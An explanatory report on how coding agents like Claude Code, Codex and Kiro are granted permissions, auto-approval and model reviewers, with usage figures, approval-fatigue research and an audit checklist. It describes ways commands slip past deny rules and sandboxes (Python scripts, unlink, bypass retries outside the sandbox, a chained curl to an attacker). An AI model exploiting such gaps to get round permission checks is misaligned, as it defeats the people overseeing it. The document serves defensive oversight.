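# Expanding permissions and auto-approval for AI agents

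## How an AI agent is given permission to act

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request for one action, known as a tool call, and a program around it, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as the dominant category today. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro.

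An agent on a person's own computer normally runs with that person's privileges, so it can open the same files and use the same saved passwords. The harness can show a permission prompt, which is a request that a person allow or deny one action before it runs. The user can also turn on auto-approve, which lets actions run without a person approving each one. Another AI model may still check these actions, or the operating system may confine them, but it's also possible that neither safeguard is in place.

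### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test". The harness passes this to the model with a description of the available tools. The fix depends on how the test fails, so the model first proposes `npm test`, a shell command that runs a JavaScript project's tests. (The shell is a text interface for starting programs.) The harness has not run the command yet.

The harness now compares the command with the user's saved rules. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets a class of commands run without one. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks them in that order and stops at the first match. A deny rule covering every command for `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, therefore also blocks the harmless `aws s3 ls`, even if the user has separately allowed it.

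If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code displays the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and up to four answers. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves an allow-rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves the command and hands later decisions to a second model. "No" rejects the command.

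After approval, the command runs and the harness returns the output. The model reads the error, proposes an edit to the source file, and then proposes to run the tests again. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) use the same request as their example and explain that Kiro used to pause before the first test run, the edit and the rerun. Three prompts are tolerable, but a session can go through hundreds of these cycles, according to Zhong and colleagues.

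Permission rules are binding because the harness enforces them. An instruction to the model, such as "never push code", influences what the model attempts but not what the harness permits. Claude Code's auto mode is a partial exception, because the reviewing model treats a boundary stated in conversation as a reason to block. But that boundary can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation, and Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

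### Reach, approval and enforcement

Discussions of agent permissions often run together three separate questions:

- **Reach:** which files, networks and credentials can the agent use? A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. An agent that holds a cloud key can act on whatever that key opens, however far from the user's laptop.
- **Approval:** who lets a given action proceed? It may be the user, a saved rule, nobody at all, or a model reviewer, meaning a separate AI model (or a separate call to the same one) that allows or blocks actions in a person's place.
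- **Enforcement:** what does the computer prevent, whatever anyone has approved? The usual instrument is a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files and networks a command can reach.

UT Austin's lecture *Permissions and sandboxing* teaches permissions as two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? Codex has a separate setting for each, `sandbox_mode` and `approval_policy`, which can be changed independently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a configuration for automated jobs that combines the `read-only` sandbox with the approval policy `never`, so the agent cannot change files and never stops to ask for approval. The number of prompts is a poor measure of a setup's safety, because an agent that prompts often but has no sandbox runs each approved command with access to everything the user's account can reach.

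Changing who approves an agent's actions does not change what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the model reviewer in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," since the agent keeps the same sandbox and network limits. Giri and Raina make a similar point about Kiro's reviewer, which does not limit what a shell command can access once it is running.

A deny rule can block some of the ways an agent might read a file and miss others. The UT Austin lecture warns that a Claude Code rule against reading `~/.ssh`, the folder where many developers keep the keys to their servers, stops Claude's file-reading tool but not the shell command `cat`, which prints a file. Anthropic now documents that the rule covers `cat` and several other recognised commands, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. A sandbox can block the script too, because the operating system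 applies the sandbox's limits to the command and every process it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes Codex the same way, with test runners and package managers inheriting the limits.

A sandbox may cover less than the user assumes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, not the built-in file tools or connections to outside services, and it is unavailable on native Windows. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code leaves the choice to the user. A later section discusses how well sandboxes contain agents.

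Two older terms from computer security are useful for deciding how much an agent should be able to access. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent fixing a failing test, for example, needs to read and edit one project folder and run the tests, but it doesn't need the user's email or the company's customer database. Blast radius means everything that one mistaken action could damage, given the agent's access. If the agent can write only to a project folder that has a backup elsewhere, the blast radius is roughly the work since the last backup. If it also has the password to the customer database, the blast radius includes the customers' records, even if the task never touches them. OpenAI's *Permissions* applies least privilege through named profiles that can, for instance, let Codex edit a project while denying it access to the files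 that hold passwords.

### The range of modes

The products use different names for similar arrangements. These are the settings in their current documentation, from the most restrictive to the least.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Plan mode (`plan`) | `read-only` sandbox | `read-workspace` preset; other actions prompt |
| Ask each time | Manual (`default`) | `untrusted` approval policy | Supervised |
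| Rules approve set classes of action | `acceptEdits`, `dontAsk` | Rules for command prefixes | Accept file changes |
| Sandbox, with prompts at its edge | Manual plus the sandbox's auto-allow setting | `workspace-write` with `on-request` | Optional local sandbox, set separately from prompts |
| Model reviewer | Auto mode (`auto`) | `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"` | Approve for me |
| Bypass | `bypassPermissions` | `--yolo` | `trust-all-tools` |

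Even the cautious settings allow some actions without asking. Claude Code's Manual mode runs file reads and a fixed list of read-only commands without a prompt, and Kiro's *Permissions* describes a similar default policy. In plan mode, Claude Code stops enforcing the ban on edits if the user started the terminal session with bypass mode available. The model is still instructed only to plan, but any edit it attempts will run without approval.

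In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code approves file edits inside the project and common file commands without asking, including `rm`, which deletes files. The user reviews the changes afterwards. The `dontAsk` mode suits automated jobs where nobody is present to answer prompts. Pre-approved actions run, and the harness refuses any action that would otherwise have caused a prompt.

Codex controls what the agent can do mainly through a sandbox. For a folder under version control (a system that records earlier versions of files), it recommends letting the agent read and edit files and run commands inside the workspace, with the network off. Codex prompts the user before the agent edits files elsewhere or goes online. For folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo, it recommends `read-only`.

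Products differ in which actions they send to a model reviewer and in whether they use one by default. Claude Code sends its reviewer most shell commands and network operations that no rule has settled, but not ordinary edits in the project folder. Codex sends only requests that would otherwise have paused for a person, such as a command that needs to leave the sandbox. Kiro applies the user's rules first and sends the remaining actions to its reviewer. Kiro's reviewer is off until the user turns it on, and Codex sends approval prompts to the user unless configured otherwise. Anthropic states that, from version 2.1.283, auto mode is Claude Code's built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor. A new Claude Code user may therefore be relying on a model reviewer without having chosen one.

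Bypass mode, often called "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), is auto-approval with no check on individual actions. Products implement it differently. The `--yolo` option in Codex removes both the approvals and the sandbox. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` still applies the user's own deny and ask rules, and it still prompts for or refuses a command it recognises as deleting the home folder. Another setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, removes the deletion prompt. Claude Code's sandbox is a separate switch, but if a command fails inside the sandbox, bypass mode can approve a second attempt outside it unless the user has turned on strict sandboxing. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which are walled off from the rest of the computer.

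### Why a shell command is hard to judge

When an agent edits a file with a built-in tool, the harness can check the file's path against a rule. A shell command reaches the harness as a string of text, which may reveal little about what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine installation. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the prompt does not show that code. Their other example is `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program. If one of the project's outside components is malicious, the build can read the user's server keys and alter the shell's configuration while the prompt shows an ordinary build command.

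Filters that check a command's text fail in two ways. A rule against `rm` does not stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that removes a file. The same command can also have different effects depending on its arguments and the files it loads. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter checked the wording of a command but missed its effect, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to make a decision. People write reports when something goes wrong, so these counts show how the checks fail but not how often.

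A Python script can do anything its user's account can do, including deleting folders, reading keys and sending data to a stranger's server. An allow-rule for every command beginning with `python` therefore permits almost everything, unless a sandbox confines the script. Claude Code suspends allow-rules such as `Bash(python*)` while a session is in auto mode, because they permit arbitrary code. OpenAI advises users to allow precise commands such as `cargo test` and to avoid broad entries for `python` or `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet.

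Even a narrow rule gives an agent considerable freedom. In the example of the failing test, the saved rule for `npm test *` covers whatever the project's test files contain on the next run, and the agent may have just rewritten those files. Kiro and Claude Code split a chained command into its parts, so a rule for `npm test *` does not also approve `npm test ; curl attacker.com`, but neither tool's splitting check examines what is inside a script.

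Some experienced users deliberately accept the exposure. The UT Austin instructor shows students a personal configuration that allows every shell command except those blocked by about 20 deny rules, which are meant to prevent well-known disasters. The instructor justifies this by saying that all the important work has a copy elsewhere and that they review the changes. In the slides, the instructor tells students not to start with this configuration, because the deny list blocks only what its rules match. Keeping copies also helps only with some kinds of harm, such as deleted files, and does nothing about a leaked key.

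### Where auto-approval came from

Users have had to choose between approval prompts and speed since the first popular agents. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal the user had set. By default it waited for the user to authorise each command. Users could approve a batch of steps in advance, or start it in "continuous mode", which removed the pauses and came with a warning that the program might run forever or do things its user would not authorise. In late 2024 the coding tool Cursor offered a "YOLO mode" that ran commands without asking, later renamed auto-run. Claude Code had a similar option, a flag named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. By default, Claude Code at the time asked before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevented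 users from starting a large task and walking away. For those users, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option between approving every action and skipping permissions altogether. It was first an optional preview for one group of customers and has since become the starting mode.

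## How much users let agents do without asking

The fullest public record of users loosening these settings comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users by the number of sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, with no manual approval at all, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the model starts work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

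The auto-approve curve covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Users who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day, so the top of the curve represents unusually heavy users. Some of them may have wanted auto-approve from the start, and lighter users may never increase their use of it in the same way.

Some users also let the agent work for longer. In the study, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the growth was confined to a very small share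 of use.

### What users have saved in their settings

An auto-approve mode usually lasts for a session, but an allow-rule stays until somebody deletes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for both as of June 2026. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands. The post gives a figure of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter, a program such as `python` or `node` that runs whatever code it receives. It describes the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent in practice. It also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

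The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that permits almost anything. In the second, about 24% of active users have such a rule.

An outside count by the security company UpGuard (2026) fits the lower reading better. UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories, and found that 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% any Node command and 2.6% any command passed to a new shell. Even if these groups didn't overlap, they would make up less than a third of the files. The comparison is loose, because one person can have many files, the count dates from January, and developers normally keep these files private.

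In UpGuard's files, the rule allowing `rm`, which deletes files, appeared in 22.2%, and the rule allowing `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, appeared in 19.7%. The rule allowing `find` appeared in 29.0%. This command searches for files, but it also has an option that runs any other program on whatever it finds, so allowing it is riskier than it appears. Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule.

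OpenAI has seen the same habit among people using Codex inside the company. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so the agent could start another copy of Codex in bypass mode. Giri and Raina sampled one week of interactive command-line sessions in Kiro and found that 13.4% started with all tools trusted.

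Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon published these figures on users' settings in posts promoting a model that reviews agents' actions, so each had a reason to show that manual approval was failing. None of them released the underlying data.

### Why the figures do not form one trend

Each percentage measures a different thing:

| Figure | Share of what | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to over 40% | Sessions with full auto-approve, by the user's experience | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 |
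| 5% to 9% | Turns that the user interrupts, by experience | Anthropic, same period |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users with a shell allow-rule | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| 62% | Users who have used bypass mode or "don't ask again" | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| 13.4% | Interactive command-line sessions that start with all tools trusted | Giri and Raina, one week in 2026 |

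A person who runs thirty sessions a week in bypass mode counts once among users and thirty times among sessions. The 62% counts users, including anyone who tried bypass mode for a single afternoon. The 25% counts sessions, but leaves out those in which the user switched to bypass partway through. Comparing the February range with the June figure doesn't show that users became more cautious, because the February range separates users by experience and the June figure averages over everybody. If many new users join, they can hold the average down even while each of them loosens their settings.

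The last two rows are the most comparable, but they describe different products with different prompts, so the gap doesn't show that Kiro's users are more careful.

Auto-approved actions also vary widely in how much they put at risk. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran without approval but inside the sandbox. The Claude Code figures do not distinguish bypass sessions on a laptop that holds passwords from those in an empty container.

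The evidence that users are letting agents do more without asking over time is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. The best evidence is Anthropic's statement that the share of users with shell allow-rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, though the wording is ambiguous and may refer only to broad rules. Part of that rise occurs because rules stay saved, so a user who saved one in March still counts in June.

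Agents have moved into more consequential work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, rose from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. An allow-rule that someone wrote while fixing tests may therefore now apply to deployments. The analysis excluded non-interactive use, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity.

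Other companies publish less data on this. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that about 7% of chats in Cursor's model-reviewed mode lead to at least one interruption of the user, but this doesn't show how many users chose the mode. In separate usage figures from Cursor, 86.6% of the most engaged group of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. A person supervising several agents at once can't read every command from each of them.

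### What practitioners say they do

Logs record clicks but not whether anyone read the prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. In answer to a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so some respondents evidently count skimming as close attention.

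Respondents do vary their scrutiny. About three quarters check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% look harder when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access. Many also have limits they say they would never cross:

- 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data.
- 58.9% would never grant access to email or other personal information.
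- 56.1% would never grant root or `sudo` access, which gives control of the whole computer.
- 23.4% would never let an agent delete files, and 69.2% are less likely to allow it than other requests.

Interviewees added passwords, access tokens and production systems to the list.

Without a sandbox, anyone who has saved a broad Python rule in their settings has in effect granted what most respondents say they would never grant. The surveys and the settings files come from different people, so they don't prove that individuals contradict themselves. But limits that users only have in mind don't restrict the agent, and hardly any of the files UpGuard collected contained a rule that would enforce such a limit.

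Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and Reddit communities about software and agents, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. The answers are also self-reported.

### Trust, fatigue, deadlines and defaults

In its February study, Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approve as growing trust, and some evidence supports this. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably.

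Fatigue would produce the same curve, because every session adds both to a user's experience of the agent and to the number of prompts they have clicked through. One interviewee, who had at first worried about permissions, described seeing similar requests again and again and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Giri and Raina write that many Kiro users turned on `trust-all-tools` after enough prompts. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), GitHub Copilot on its default approvals stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including each time it rechecked a word count.

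Which permissions users loosen is better evidence of trust or fatigue than how fast they loosen them. A user who had come to trust an agent with particular jobs would probably allow those jobs and keep prompts for the rest. A rule that allows every `python` command doesn't make that distinction and mainly serves to stop the prompts. Users also still exercise judgement when the question seems worth it, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. Fatigue therefore looks like the better explanation for the broad saved rules. Trust is more plausible for the very long turns, where a user has deliberately handed over a large task.

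Deadlines also affect how closely users supervise agents. One interviewee with three hours to deliver said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that people may delegate to a system they trust less when they are tired, short of time or lack the expertise to do the work themselves. In its experiment, participants answered questions about videos with an AI's help. After each response, they rated their trust and chose whether to reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it while keeping control, or delegate fully. The trust ratings only partly reflected how much control people kept.

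Pressure at work doesn't always lead users to loosen permissions, however. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Some of the change comes from product design rather than a shift in attitude. Claude Code asked for approval by default when Anthropic ran the February study, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had. UpGuard points out that when Claude Code offers to save an allow-rule, the rule can cover a command with any arguments.

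In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that Cursor had already ticked an "Enable Auto-review" box in an approval prompt. A reply confirmed that clicking "Run" with the box ticked changes the user's run mode globally, and conceded that this "isn't clear enough on consent".

Vendors have since changed the defaults. Cursor, like Claude Code, now has a model review the agent's actions by default for new users. Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default* reports a similar change for Autopilot, the Copilot permission level at which agents approve their own actions. But users still set their default permission level separately, so the release may only have made Autopilot available to everyone. Once a default changes, a rise in auto-approved sessions is no longer good evidence that users chose auto-approval. The share of sessions in bypass mode could even fall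 while fewer users approve any actions themselves.

Users also sometimes have good reason to supervise agents less closely. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they pay less attention to prompts when the agent runs in a sandbox. Whether that confidence is justified depends on what the sandbox covers.

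### Whether interruptions replace approvals

Anthropic argues that experienced users have stopped approving each action in advance and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something needs correcting. This is consistent with the survey, in which 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is weak evidence that interrupting protects anyone from a dangerous action. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise once the prompts disappeared even if the user paid less attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, according to the study. The published curves average everyone at a given level of experience, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

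People mostly interrupt Claude to get better work. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users found Claude slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons.

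Users may also notice a harmful action too late to stop it. According to Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, each user message sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. The average was 12 in sessions where the user showed expert knowledge of the task and five for novices. A user can stop a long refactoring halfway and lose little, but a command that deletes a database or sends an email may finish before anyone has read it.

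Users may also have shifted their oversight to the end of the task. In the survey, 52.3% check the result once the agent has finished. But 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Amplifying examined 230 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that agents had written and projects had accepted in May and early June 2026, and found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and a developer working alone may read a change carefully without leaving a formal review. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that people later check the work they let agents do without approval.

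So some users have changed how they oversee agents, but the interruption figures can't show how many, or whether the new kind of oversight catches important mistakes.

### Always-on agents

All of these counts are based on sessions that a person starts and in which the agent eventually stops. Products launched in autumn 2026 don't work this way. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions.

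OpenAI launched its always-on agents, Dots, on 29 September. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that when nobody is working with a Dot, it reads the user's connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

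This design seems cautious because the unprompted work is read-only, but it also needs broad standing access to private information, including access to email, which 58.9% of survey respondents said they would never grant. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a limited launch would help the company learn how people use Dots. OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December. Usage figures comparable to those for coding agents do not seem to be public yet. Useful figures would have to count connected accounts and the actions a Dot is allowed to take in each, because sessions and turns reveal little about an agent that runs continuously.

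### A short permission audit

An audit of one person's agents can take less than an hour. For a team, an administrator should repeat it on every machine and shared account where an agent runs.

1. **Record how each agent starts.** In Claude Code the setting is `defaultMode`. In Codex, list `sandbox_mode`, `approval_policy` and `approvals_reviewer` together, because they interact: OpenAI notes that with `approval_policy` set to `never`, a model reviewer has nothing to review. In VS Code, check `chat.permissions.default` and `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`. GitHub (2026) lets users choose a permission level for each session, and a user can also turn on global auto-approval by typing `/yolo` into the chat, so ask people what they use as well as reading the files. Search scripts and shortcuts for `--yolo`, `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and `trust-all-tools`.

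2. **List the saved rules.** Anthropic's *How we approach security* recommends the `/permissions` command for this. Search every project folder for `.claude/settings.local.json` too, because old projects keep their rules. For Codex, read `config.toml` and any `.rules` files.

3. **Mark the rules that permit more than they appear to.** These include any that allow `python`, `node`, `bash`, `find`, `sed` or `awk` with any arguments, since each can run other commands or change files. Then mark `curl`, `rm` and `git push`.

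4. **Look for passwords inside the rules.** Choosing "allow always" can save the entire command, including any access token typed into it. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 published JavaScript packages. It found 428 that contained a Claude Code settings file, and 33 of those files held credentials. Replace any credential that turns up in a published file, since deleting the file does not recall the copies.

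5. **Write down what the agent must never reach, and check that something enforces it.** For each item, look for a deny rule or a sandbox limit. If there is neither, the agent can probably reach it already.

Permission creep is easiest to see by comparing two audits, so it helps to save the results of each. The clearest sign is a broad rule that nobody can remember adding or connect to current work. Another is a starting mode that changed without anyone deciding to change it, perhaps through an update or a ticked box. Other signs are a bypass mode that someone turned on for a throwaway project and now uses in a work repository, and an allow list that keeps growing while the deny list stays empty. A fall in the number of prompts is also worth investigating, because it is good news if a sandbox now contains the work but a warning if the only change is a rule allowing `python`.

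## Whether people still read what they approve

Most agent products still rely on permission prompts for part of their safety. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works. A prompt protects users only if they read it, understand it and are willing to refuse. Approval fatigue means that users pay less attention to permission prompts as they keep appearing. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified it as a core vulnerability.

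### What approval rates can show

Users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and in August Anthropic reported 97%. In the week of Kiro sessions that Giri and Raina sampled, users approved 97.1%. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, so for every 1,000 tool calls, users saw about 158 prompts and refused four or five.

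A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects those 5 and approves 99.5%. A user who rejects 3% turns down 30, six times the number that are dangerous. Those 30 could include all of the dangerous requests or none, because people also reject harmless ones, for instance when the agent has misunderstood the task or picked a clumsy method.

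| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected (of 5) | Harmless requests rejected (of 995) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches every danger and also corrects the agent | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Corrects the agent but misses every danger | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The rise from 93% to 97% between March and August could reflect a change in the mix of prompts that people still had to answer, so it doesn't show that they paid less attention. Over those months, some users moved to auto mode, others saved new allow-rules, and newer models may have made fewer requests worth refusing. Any of these would change the mix. Anthropic also didn't explain how it calculated either figure.

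Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is the most useful comparison. But they are often just asking for a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command. Testing that requires knowing in advance which requests are dangerous.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a test and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

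The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's model reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers rejected 6 that it allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
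| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Under these conditions, having a person review whatever the model let through would have added very little protection.

Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue within the session lowered the testers' rate, but it can't account for most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command early on, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down.

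With this many testers, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 16% because of chance. The larger uncertainty is whether testers behave like developers. The testers weren't risking their own files or customers, and research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a 2007 laboratory study in which 53% of all participants clicked through a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

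Developers working on their own systems would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. In the 2007 study, 64% of participants using real passwords heeded the warning, compared with 47% of all participants. Increasing the testers' rate by the same proportion gives a rough estimate of 18% to 19%, still far below auto mode's rate. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, or may only have made them more eager to finish the coding task.

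Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether one developer in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing, or whether every developer notices about one dangerous command in seven. An employer would give approvals to the careful readers in the first case and stop relying on approvals in the second. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret because it compares different people. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the planted command appeared.

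The choice of commands probably favoured both kinds of reviewer, because a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task is easier to spot than an agent's real mistake, which may look like a sensible next step. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the post announcing auto mode as the default. In March it was more cautious, writing that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the model is "arguably a regression". The study measured the average tester, so it doesn't contradict this.

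Even with these reservations, the study is the best available evidence, and the laboratory setting alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The testers' performance also contrasts with the 47.7% of practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they read permission requests carefully. People may miss so much for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Repetition

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they have seen many times. The usual explanation is that the brain builds a model of the thing on first sight and compares later sightings with it. When they match, the brain responds less, even though the person hasn't decided to ignore it. Permission prompts encourage habituation because they share a layout and only the command changes.

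In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure habituation to computer warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) found a similar decline for warnings and neutral images in several brain regions, so a warning's importance doesn't seem to prevent habituation. They also saw rising activity in a brain network that researchers associate with mind wandering.

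In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week and found that attention to the warnings fell across the week. It recovered partly overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. In a second experiment, participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks, and by the end they heeded the warnings substantially less often. A night's rest may therefore restore only some of a developer's lost attention. People who had already answered thousands of similar dialogs elsewhere would be expected to score low early in a session, as the testers did.

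An older experiment closely resembles Anthropic's. According to Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The tasks differed, so the similarity to Anthropic's 13.6% is probably a coincidence, but in both experiments people missed new text in a familiar box. A follow-up in 2014 found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

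If each prompt uses up some attention, adding prompts could eventually make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews, and then becomes less reliable by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

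With *C* set to 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum at the 65th review. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most chosen to be hard to judge. A filter scored the risk of each action and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. The share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 57% when the filter sent every action to 42% when it sent 64% of the actions, even though the filter then let some dangerous actions pass unreviewed.

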